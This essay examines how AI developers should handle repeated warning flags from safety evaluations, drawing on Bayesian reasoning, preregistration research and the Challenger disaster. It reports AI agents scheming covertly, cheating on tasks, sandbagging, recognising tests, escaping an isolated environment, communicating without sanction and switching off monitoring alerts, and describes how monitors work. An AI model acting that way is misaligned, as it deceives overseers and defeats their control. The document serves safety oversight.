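# Pre-committed decision rules for repeated warning results in AI safety evaluations

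## Flags, safety frameworks and the problem of repeated results

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release and, increasingly, during training and internal use. A *flag* is an evaluation or monitoring result that, taken at face value, points to a dangerous capability or behaviour. It is a *false positive* if the system lacks that capability or behaviour. Developers often have a *false-positive explanation*, a specific account of how the error could have happened, such as a faulty grading program or a misconfigured test.

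A *pre-committed rule* ties particular results to particular actions, and a developer sets it before seeing the results. Whether developers should adopt such rules matters most when flags recur, because a developer can explain away each flag in a long series separately without acting.

### Three kinds of result

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe such tests as checks for particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In an uplift trial, evaluators give one group of people access to the model and compare their progress on a task with that of a group without it. In other tests, they give the model a laboratory or hacking problem directly and score its output. *Common Elements of Frontier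 AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that Anthropic used both kinds of test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials with novices, tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public biology benchmark.

A flag from a capability evaluation is usually a score above a threshold. Often this is an *alert threshold*, which the developer sets below the level of real concern to get early warning. A flag can also be a written judgement. For example, OpenAI concluded that, before it added safeguards, models like its deep research agent were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

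A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI and Apollo Research put models into staged situations and counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports rates of 13% for its o3 model and 8.7% for o4-mini. After OpenAI trained both to reason about a written anti-scheming policy before acting, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%, though rare but serious failures remained. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing firm Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026 it listed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

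Whether a behaviour that appears in 8% of runs counts as a flag depends on the threshold, and the right threshold is far from obvious. A developer might reasonably worry about some behaviours after a single run, while a low rate of others may reflect only the ordinary unreliability of current models.

A monitoring alert arises while a model is running, whether in training, in an evaluation with some other purpose or in daily use inside the company. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes OpenAI's monitoring process in stages. Small classifiers read patterns in the model's internal activity and pass on anything suspicious. OpenAI designed them to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms as a result. It also forwards a random 5% of the activity they let through, to look for misses. An AI reviewer then reads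 the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and human responders can step in. When an agent reached the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September 2026, the system raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

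Anyone counting such flags needs to know which stage each came from, because an alert that has survived an investigation is much stronger evidence than a hit from the first classifiers, which is weak by design. It is harder to establish how many real cases go undetected. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure its miss rate on open-ended real-world traffic.

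### From results to safeguards

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks. The first appeared in late 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that reduces the risk, such as closer monitoring, restricted access or a pause.

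People in the field call this structure an if-then commitment. In the standard example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sets out two decisions in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first decides whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it does, the developer must then judge whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to deploy the model or continue training it. The Forum treats crossing a capability threshold as the start of a period of heightened risk, which may warrant closer assessment and stronger baseline protection, rather than as proof that harm will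 follow.

This arrangement is weakest where test results have to be compared with thresholds. A capability threshold describes what people could do with the model's help, and most developers word theirs qualitatively. A test only measures performance on a proxy task. Someone has to infer from the score whether the model could help novices make weapons, and that inference can overstate or understate what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues list several sources of error. Models can find the right answers to multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. They can also underperform, a pattern known as sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments, and they increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use. Once many models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer be used to distinguish between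 them. The results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points, depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use.

If anything, newer models have made this worse. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the biology results, which fell slightly on one group of tests and rose slightly on a harder group. Thezvi doubted that the model belonged in OpenAI's top risk tier, but was not confident that it didn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own safety argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Anthropic has also argued, in a paper covered by Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety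 evaluations*, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops.

A developer with a single flag therefore has legitimate reasons to doubt it, as it would with a clean result. Some developers have taken precautions despite such doubts. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show a crossed threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

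### The series that nobody decides about

Repeated flags are harder to handle than a single one. Suppose that in March a model cheats on a coding test, and the team finds a loophole in the grader. In May a later version reaches a server that should have been closed to it, and an engineer traces this to a wrong setting. In August a biology score passes its alert threshold, and the reviewers point out that some of the questions had leaked into the training data. Each explanation may well be right, but the people who use it to close one case may never have heard of the other two.

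OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access and unsanctioned communication between agents in late May, but, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts, the significance of that communication was not apparent to the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July. By October, the company's agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and OpenAI said it was assessing whether such cases indicated a wider propensity to avoid monitoring. It did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. Whether there is a propensity depends on the whole series of cases, and the question is awkward to take up afterwards if no one has decided in advance how many cases would indicate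 one.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem it calls "risk creep". Some developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to what is already available. If each model adds only a little, the total risk grows even though no release crosses a threshold. With repeated flags, the evidence accumulates, though the risk may have been there from the start. Both procedures have the same flaw, which is that people decide about each release or flag separately and nobody decides about them together.

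A rule that closed this hole would have to settle three matters, which are easy to run together.

- **Which flags count?** A developer might admit only scores above an alert threshold, or also monitoring alerts that survive an investigation. It must decide, too, how to treat a *shared artefact*, one fault in the testing that can produce many flags.
- **How many flags trigger what?** One flag might call for a rerun with a different grader, and several for restricted access or a pause.
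- **Who must establish that a flag is a false positive?** This is the *burden of proof*. If it lies with those who want to carry on, an unexplained flag stands; if it lies with those who want to stop, the same flag lapses. The difference shows at the deadline, when the dispute is still open and some *default action* has to follow.

A developer can answer one of these questions without answering the others. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot determine within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false positive. This rule assigns the burden of proof for each alert separately. It does not settle what should happen to a model with twenty alerts if the team finds an innocent explanation for each within 30 minutes.

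### One flag in numbers

An example with invented figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, illustrates the problem and is used again in later sections. A developer runs one round of tests on each successive version of a model. A round returns a flag 5% of the time if the model is harmless and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. Before any testing, the developer puts the probability of danger at 1%. For simplicity, we assume that either all the versions are dangerous or none is.

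Bayes' rule tells the developer how to revise the 1% after a result. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those before the result, and the posterior odds those after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the result is if the system is dangerous than if it is not. For a flag in this example it is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so one flag gives

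1/99 × 8 = 8/99

Odds of 8 to 99 correspond to a probability of 8 / (8 + 99), or about 7.5%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Of 10,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would return a flag in a given round. Of the 9,900 harmless models, 495 would also return a flag. So only 40 of the 535 flagged models would be dangerous.

Someone who dismisses the first flag will therefore be right more than nine times in ten, so explaining flags away comes naturally and no single dismissal looks like a mistake. Yet the flag makes danger about seven and a half times as probable as before. A clean round moves the estimate much less, because in this example even a dangerous model produces no flag in six rounds out of ten. The likelihood ratio for a clean round is 0.60 / 0.95, or roughly 0.63, which lowers the estimate from 1% to about 0.6%.

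The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. A developer that began at 10%, perhaps because an earlier model had come close to a capability threshold, would have prior odds of 1 to 9 and would reach 47% after the same flag. Two people who agree about the quality of the test can therefore still disagree about how to respond to its result.

Under Bayes' rule, the 7.5% becomes the prior for the next round. But a developer that dismisses each flag as a false positive starts every round from 1%, however many flags arrive. Returning to 1% is correct if the developer can show that the grader would have flagged any model, dangerous or harmless, because the flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the grader is only possibly faulty, the likelihood ratio is between 1 and 8, and the estimate should stay between 1% and 7.5%.

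## Why fix the rule before the results arrive

A developer that resets its estimate to 1% after every flag is making an arithmetic mistake, but its staff may never notice because each reset has an explanation, which may be a good one. *Post hoc reinterpretation* means changing one's interpretation of a result after seeing it. The case for pre-committed rules depends largely on how easily careful and honest people do this.

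People who work on safety evaluations already accept part of that case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want experts to agree on capability thresholds while designing the tests, because a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one during the final assessment. But the Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question, and in Gekker and colleagues' worked example, experts analyse the results and then decide. Experts can therefore change how they interpret the results even if the threshold stays fixed.

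### Why a single flag settles so little

Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from the hypothesis, the experimenter must also assume that the instruments work and that the background theory is right. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but logic alone does not identify which. W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that a person can keep any statement by making large enough changes to their other beliefs.

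For a flag, the reasoning looks like this. Let H be the claim that the model is harmless, and let A₁ to Aₙ be assumptions about the test:

if H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then a flag is very unlikely

A warning result counts against the claim that a model is safe only if other assumptions hold, for example that the grader marks answers correctly, that the test server has no route to the internet, and that the questions never appeared in the training data. A reviewer who sees a warning can therefore reject either the claim or one of these assumptions. Rejecting an assumption is easier, because there are many to choose from and the repair takes an afternoon, whereas rejecting the claim may prevent the model's release. A clean result leaves the same freedom, since anyone convinced that the model is dangerous can suggest that it recognised the test and held back.

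In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), Imre Lakatos tried to separate good ways of rescuing a theory from contrary evidence from bad ones. He called a rescue progressive if it predicted something new that then proved true, and degenerating if it only accommodated the anomaly at hand. He imagined an astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path. To preserve Newton's theory, the astronomer proposes an unseen second planet, then a cloud of dust that hides it, then a magnetic field that disturbed the instruments sent to find the cloud. Such a rescue can succeed. Astronomers explained the irregular motion of Uranus by an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. They tried the same with Mercury, but never found the planet they proposed, Vulcan.

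His test works well on false-positive explanations. If a wrong setting caused a flag, the flag should disappear when engineers correct the setting and come back when they restore it. If leaked questions inflated a biology score, the model should do noticeably worse on fresh questions of the same difficulty. These checks can give a team evidence for its explanation beyond its plausibility.

Lakatos did not say when to abandon a degenerating programme, however. He allowed that one might recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that if it is reasonable to wait, it is also reasonable to wait a little longer. Nor can logic alone determine how many flags should make a developer stop defending the assumption that its model is harmless. Somebody has to choose the number, and it is easier to choose fairly before anyone knows which release it will delay.

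### How honest reviewers reach the convenient answer

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes the mechanism in the research literature. Testing data involves choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. Researchers who *preregister* a study record these choices before they see the data. Researchers who fish for results try many tests and report the best one. The paper is mainly concerned with a third case, in which researchers run only one test but would have run a different one, for equally good reasons, if the data had come out differently. Because they ran only one, they can sincerely deny fishing, and they wrongly conclude that their result is as trustworthy as a preregistered one.

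One of their examples is a study linking men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers found no significant link among men in general, but reported that the link was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this interaction was not statistically significant until they dropped two questionnaire items as unreliable. Dropping unreliable items is good practice, but the researchers might never have examined those items if the interaction had been significant from the start. Rubin (2017) makes the general point that if the decision to keep an item depends on the sample in hand, another sample would have led to another analysis.

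When a biology score passes its alert threshold, an evaluation team may look for leaked questions, find a few, and remove them, which brings the score below the threshold. The team is right to remove them, but it has less reason to look for a broken tool or short time limit that may have held down a comfortably low score. Over many tests, reviewers will correct the errors that raise scores and leave in place those that lower them, even if every correction is sound.

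Finding a plausible innocent explanation for a flag may tell reviewers little about whether the model is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers have six standard explanations to try, and each looks plausible for 30% of flags, independently of the others and whether or not the model is dangerous. The chance that none looks plausible is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so reviewers will find an innocent explanation for about 88% of flags, including 88% of those that point to a real danger. The problem is smaller when results are clear-cut. Gelman and Loken note that multiple possible analyses do little harm where real differences are large and measurements are precise. A model that solves every hard problem in a set is harder to explain away than one that scores two points above the threshold.

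Talk of cheating makes it harder to see that honest people can also reinterpret results after seeing them. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, a post about a food researcher whose work had come under attack, Gelman (2018) worried that researchers who do not falsify data will assume their methods are fine. A developer likewise cannot rule out such reinterpretation by pointing to the integrity of its staff.

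Motives add to the effect. In "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and give it up if they can't. Their wishes affect which memories they search and which standards of proof they apply. She reviewed one of her own experiments, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was bad for women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing at stake, consumption made no such difference, which counts against the idea that heavy coffee drinkers were less convinced because they knew more about coffee. In her account, motives influence conclusions most when the evidence is ambiguous, and evaluation results usually are.

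*Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* lists seven common ways researchers respond to unwelcome results in trials of prevention programmes, among them not publishing, running spurious analyses of subgroups, and forecasting that the benefit will appear later. The paper describes these responses as rational under a complex set of incentives and constraints, and does not accuse researchers, its own authors included, of being underhand.

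### What changed when heart trials declared their outcomes

If post hoc choices affect results, results should change once researchers can no longer make those choices. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a change in heart medicine. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, each with direct costs above $500,000 a year. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered beforehand, while all 25 published from 2000 on had registered before publication with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where investigators must declare their *primary outcome*, the measure by which they will judge the treatment.

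| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, unregistered | Published from 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The fall is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but it is harder to attribute to registration. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo rose only from 60% to 64%, so tougher comparisons do not explain the fall. Industry money does not explain it either, since they would expect it to push results towards benefit. But they acknowledge that better routine care may have made it harder for any new treatment to show an advantage. The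 institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

Another reason for doubt is that, by their listed start years, 12 of the 25 registered trials began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Investigators must have registered those trials after designing them, though registration may still have restricted how they reported their results.

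Another of their findings does not depend on comparing two periods. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 had a significant positive result on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a declared outcome, almost half might have been able to report success, close to the 57% that did in the earlier period. This shows that earlier investigators had the opportunity to choose a favorable outcome after seeing the results, but not that they took it, and some of those secondary effects may have been real. Still, the 12 out of 25 is the most useful number in the study for designing an evaluation rule, because it indicates how different a conclusion the same data could have supported.

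### Challenger: how acceptable damage grew

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the loss to a failed joint in the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each such joint against hot gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected the gas to reach the rings, and the Commission reconstructed what happened when it did.

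| Flight | Damage | How NASA and Thiokol dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring, the deepest ever found in a joint between booster segments | The top-level review before the next flight received no report; Thiokol suspected holes in the insulating putty |
| February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory ring had sealed with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion |
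| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot beyond primary rings and, for the first time, heat effects on a secondary ring | Thiokol noted that cold made leakage more likely but judged the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its secondary ring lost 0.032 inches | Engineers blamed a leak check at too low a pressure and raised the pressure |

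The explanations were reasonable, since holes in the putty did let jets of gas reach the rings. But when a ring lost nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches, the managers kept the calculation by adding the condition that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed. They then relied on the stronger leak check to ensure that rings would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints was suspect too. The leak check's higher pressure also made more holes in the putty. As NASA raised the pressure in stages, the share of flights with O-ring damage or leakage in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

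A member of the Commission suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, that NASA had found more erosion than it expected and decided it still had a margin. Mulloy agreed. Richard Feynman, another member, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to worry less about the next flight.

NASA did have a rule that an unresolved problem with a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle counted as a constraint on launching, unless someone supplied a sufficient rationale for flying anyway. Mulloy imposed such a constraint in July 1985, then waived it for the six flights before *Challenger*'s last. That last launch had no recorded waiver because the tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was an error. The officials at the top two levels of the launch decision did not know the constraint existed.

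On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The Commission's record of the teleconference that followed is mostly testimony, and the participants remembered the call's tone differently. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. NASA's side pressed the engineer Roger Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he could not. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private for half an hour. One of them asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation.

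Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His engineers could not prove this because O-rings had held despite damage before. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The Commission found that no safety or reliability engineer joined the call because nobody had thought to invite one.

The flight record contained better evidence than either side used that night. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The Commission made this comparison after the accident, so it deserves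 some of the suspicion that Gelman and Loken direct at analyses chosen after the fact. But Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, so the pattern was probably not invented in hindsight.

Mulloy's defence is awkward for anyone who wants rules fixed in advance, because he used an argument against late rule changes to set a warning aside. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under existing criteria that did not mention joint temperature. He also interpreted an existing limit in a way that allowed the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor had been qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this figure referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F.

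In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), an influential account of the case, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what she called the normalization of deviance. Each time the engineers and managers accepted a departure from the design, it became part of the baseline for judging the next. She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, the warnings that seem obvious now were weak at the time, mixed with reassurance, or so frequent that they became routine.

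Charles Perrow thought this too kind. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he objected that she had explained the decision by culture rather than power, since managers had overridden engineers who opposed the launch. The Commission had also been harsher, concluding, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

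The testimony partly supports both sides. Hardy found the teleconference much like other discussions of flight readiness, and Boisjoly himself had accepted a rationale for flying in ordinary weather. Yet in July 1985 Boisjoly had written that Thiokol risked losing a flight, and by the end of that year his colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, so at least some engineers had stopped treating the damage as normal. If Vaughan is right, a fixed rule is useful mainly because it makes drift visible to people who would otherwise miss it. On Perrow's account, a rule helps only if the managers it restrains cannot waive it by themselves. This is also a single case, famous because it ended in disaster, and we cannot tell from it how often organisations accept anomalies and turn out to be right.

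### The Bayesian objection

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal Bayesian reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. The best argument against pre-commitment rests on this result. Such a reasoner would update on each flag, everything the investigation found, and all earlier flags, then choose the best action. A fixed rule would add nothing if it matched that choice and would make the decision worse if it didn't. A rule that responds only to whether a flag occurred also ignores any differences between flags.

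The earlier example can show how much is lost. Suppose that a perfect investigation can separate flags that a test fault would have produced anyway from sound ones:

| | Harmless model | Dangerous model | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag due to a fault | 4% | 4% | 1 | 1% |
| Sound flag | 1% | 36% | 36 | 27% |
| Any flag, uninvestigated | 5% | 40% | 8 | 7.5% |

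Someone who ignores the investigation gets 7.5% for every flag, which is too high for one kind and much too low for the other.

An ideal Bayesian also has little reason to care about analyses that nobody ran. Gelman and Loken call their framework *frequentist*, which means judging a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many hypothetical repetitions. Gelman (2014), in *In one of life's horrible ironies*, discussed the forking-paths paper alongside an earlier one he had written with Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima in 2012, which argued that researchers usually need not worry about multiple comparisons. Its remedy was a model that estimates all the comparisons together and pulls the noisier ones towards the average. A developer could similarly analyse its whole series of flags jointly, without fixing a cut-off.

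The usual reply is that no developer employs ideal Bayesians, and the same example gives this reply some support. Suppose the investigator recognises every real fault but also persuades herself that there is a fault in three out of four sound flags. She then reports a fault in 4.75% of rounds with a harmless model (4% plus three quarters of 1%) and in 31% with a dangerous one (4% plus three quarters of 36%). The likelihood ratio of her report is 31/4.75, or about 6.5. She believes the probability of danger is back at 1%, but anyone who knew her habits would put it at 6.2%, a little below the 7.5% for an uninvestigated flag.

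This is itself Bayesian reasoning, because it weighs the explanation as evidence in light of the tendencies of the person who produced it. But she cannot easily observe her own tendencies, especially if Kunda is right that motivated people feel they are being objective. Her employer is poorly placed to correct her, since it loses money when a release is delayed. Regulators, customers and the public are worse placed still, because they usually can't inspect her reasoning and cannot learn whether she misreads three in four sound flags or one in ten. If the developer has published beforehand what it will accept as proof of a fault, these outsiders can at least check whether it kept to that standard.

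The same arithmetic shows a limit to this reply. If the investigator misread only one sound flag in ten, a report of a fault would leave the probability of danger at 1.8%, and a rule that ignored her report would waste good information. The case for a rule is therefore weaker where reviewers are free from pressure and outsiders can see their work. A rule can also specify which checks would clear a flag, instead of only counting flags, and so keep much of the value of an investigation.

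### Can a bad test have a good rule?

Aba Szollosi and colleagues raised a different objection in "Is Preregistration Worthwhile?" (2020), arguing that preregistration treats the wrong problem. In their view, a statistical test is informative only if its hypothesis follows closely from a theory, and writing the hypothesis down in advance does not strengthen a weak link between the two. Researchers can preregister a poor theory and find support for it, while a good theory would already constrain the analysis.

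The criticism is fairly serious for AI evaluations. Fixing a score of 60% on a biology test as the trigger a year ahead does not make that score a good measure of whether a novice could build a weapon. Commitment could even do harm, by binding the developer to a weak test that nobody would trust after seeing the results. NASA's launch criteria had this defect because they left out the temperature of the joints.

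Defenders of preregistration mostly answer that it serves another purpose. Daniël Lakens, in "The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science" (2019), argued that it lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how readily the result could have gone against the claim. Outsiders cannot easily judge this if the researchers could have changed the test after seeing the data. Brian Nosek and colleagues, in "Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile" (2019), added that planning is a skill that improves with practice, and that researchers may depart from a plan if they disclose it. These are good answers to the charge that preregistration is pointless, but Szollosi and colleagues seem to be right that it cannot fix a rule built on an uninformative test. A developer has to establish how scores relate to dangers whether or not it commits to a rule in advance.

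Fixing everything in advance would not make sense either. Gelman and Loken report that in their own research they have often thought of important patterns only after looking at the data. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, discusses open-ended analysis, in which discovery depends on following what turns up. An engineer who investigates a strange flag needs the same freedom. A pre-committed rule can allow this and fix only what the developer does with the model in the meantime. Thiokol and NASA, for example, could have kept the shuttle grounded and studied the joint for as long as they liked.

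## Which kinds of flags count, and how much repetition adds

Anyone writing a rule that takes effect after "three flags" has to define what counts as one flag. A week of testing might contain three flags or sixty, depending on whether the count is of tests, model versions or *transcripts* (the records of everything a model wrote and did in a single run). Choosing the unit after seeing the results would let a developer shrink the number or a critic inflate it.

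### What counts as one flag

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, shows how much the unit of counting can matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts but had drawn five responses to each prompt. Counted by prompt, the rate is about 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

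Another drawback of counting transcripts is that the count grows with the amount of testing. A model that cheats in 8% of runs produces about 8 flags in 100 runs and 80 in 1,000, so a developer that tests thoroughly looks worse than one that hardly tests. For this kind of behaviour, it makes more sense to run each test a fixed number of times on each version and record one flag if the rate exceeds a threshold. Interactive attacks need a larger unit of counting. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes and adapts each to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

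A rule also has to specify what happens to old flags when a new version arrives. If the count resets to zero, a developer that produces a version every month may never reach three flags, but carrying every flag over may trigger the rule for behaviour that retraining has removed. One compromise is to keep each flag at least until the developer has repeated the relevant test on the new version. A single clean result should not erase the flag, since clean rounds are weak evidence, and in the running example it takes five of them to cancel one flag.

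### When one flag is enough

Some flags concern what a model can do. A model that writes one working exploit for a well-defended system has the ability to do so, even if its next twenty attempts fail. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If a procedure would yield a reproducible finding by mistake with probability ε, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε. A 1% chance of a mistake gives a factor of 100. But the procedure must be selective. A red team that extracts harmful output from 90% of acceptable models and 90% of dangerous ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its success doesn't help distinguish between them.

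Flags about a model's tendencies usually matter when they recur, since an occasional shortcut in a coding task is weak evidence of how the model generally behaves. A single flag can be enough if it is severe. A developer might reasonably act on one credible sign that an agent had copied itself to an outside server, because a second sign might come too late.

A severity scale should therefore keep apart how bad the behaviour would be and how sure the reviewers are that it happened. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used a scale that combines them. They were grading faults in tests, not dangerous behaviour:

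| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a fault |
| 1 | Ambiguous evidence |
| 2 | A clear fault that does not appear to affect the test's validity |
| 3 | A clear fault that changes which tasks a model passes |

They counted grades 2 and 3 as flags. That works for their purpose, but on a scale built the same way for dangerous behaviour, an ambiguous sign of self-copying would get a 1 and be excluded, while a certain but trivial breach would get a 2 and count as a flag.

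Another approach ignores the number of flags. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) orders tests by the severity of the danger they can detect and takes the highest level that any test detects as its estimate. This suits a developer that wants early warning. However, the paper's model assumes that a test never detects a level of danger the system has not reached. Real tests can give such false positives, so the highest result becomes less trustworthy as more tests are added. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate, a harmless model would raise at least one flag 64% of the time. It seems safer to act on a single flag only if its test is rarely wrong or the flag has survived an investigation, and to count the other flags together.

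### Combining tests and evaluators

Mohl and colleagues also compared two ways of combining flags. They had two language models scan the same transcripts, and people then graded a sample. For one kind of fault, where the model under test could get at the answers, the results were:

| Rule | Share of real faults caught | Share of sound transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 70% | 16% |
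| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 42% | 5% |
| Flag if either scanner flags | 75% | 20% |
| Flag if the average grade is at least 2 | 39% | 4% |

The either-scanner rule is better for choosing cases to investigate, but a flag under the averaging rule is stronger evidence. Although the averaging rule mostly requires the two scanners to agree, it gained little from the second one. A flag from Sonnet alone has a likelihood ratio of about 8 (42/5), and a flag under the averaging rule has a ratio of about 10 (39/4). If the scanners had erred independently, a flag from both would have had a ratio of about 37. The comparison is rough, because the averaging rule also admits cases that one scanner graded 3 and the other 1, and the small percentages are uncertain. Still, the second scanner added much less evidence than counting it as an independent opinion would suggest.

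Outside evaluators have less to lose from a delayed release, so they have less reason to interpret results conveniently. But if they run the developer's test with the developer's grader, their flag confirms only that the result repeats. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the tests in a suite overlap, because each test rests on assumptions about how a model will approach a problem, and another test can reveal that an assumption is wrong. For this to work, the tests should check for the same danger in different ways.

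### Why a run of flags can stop adding up

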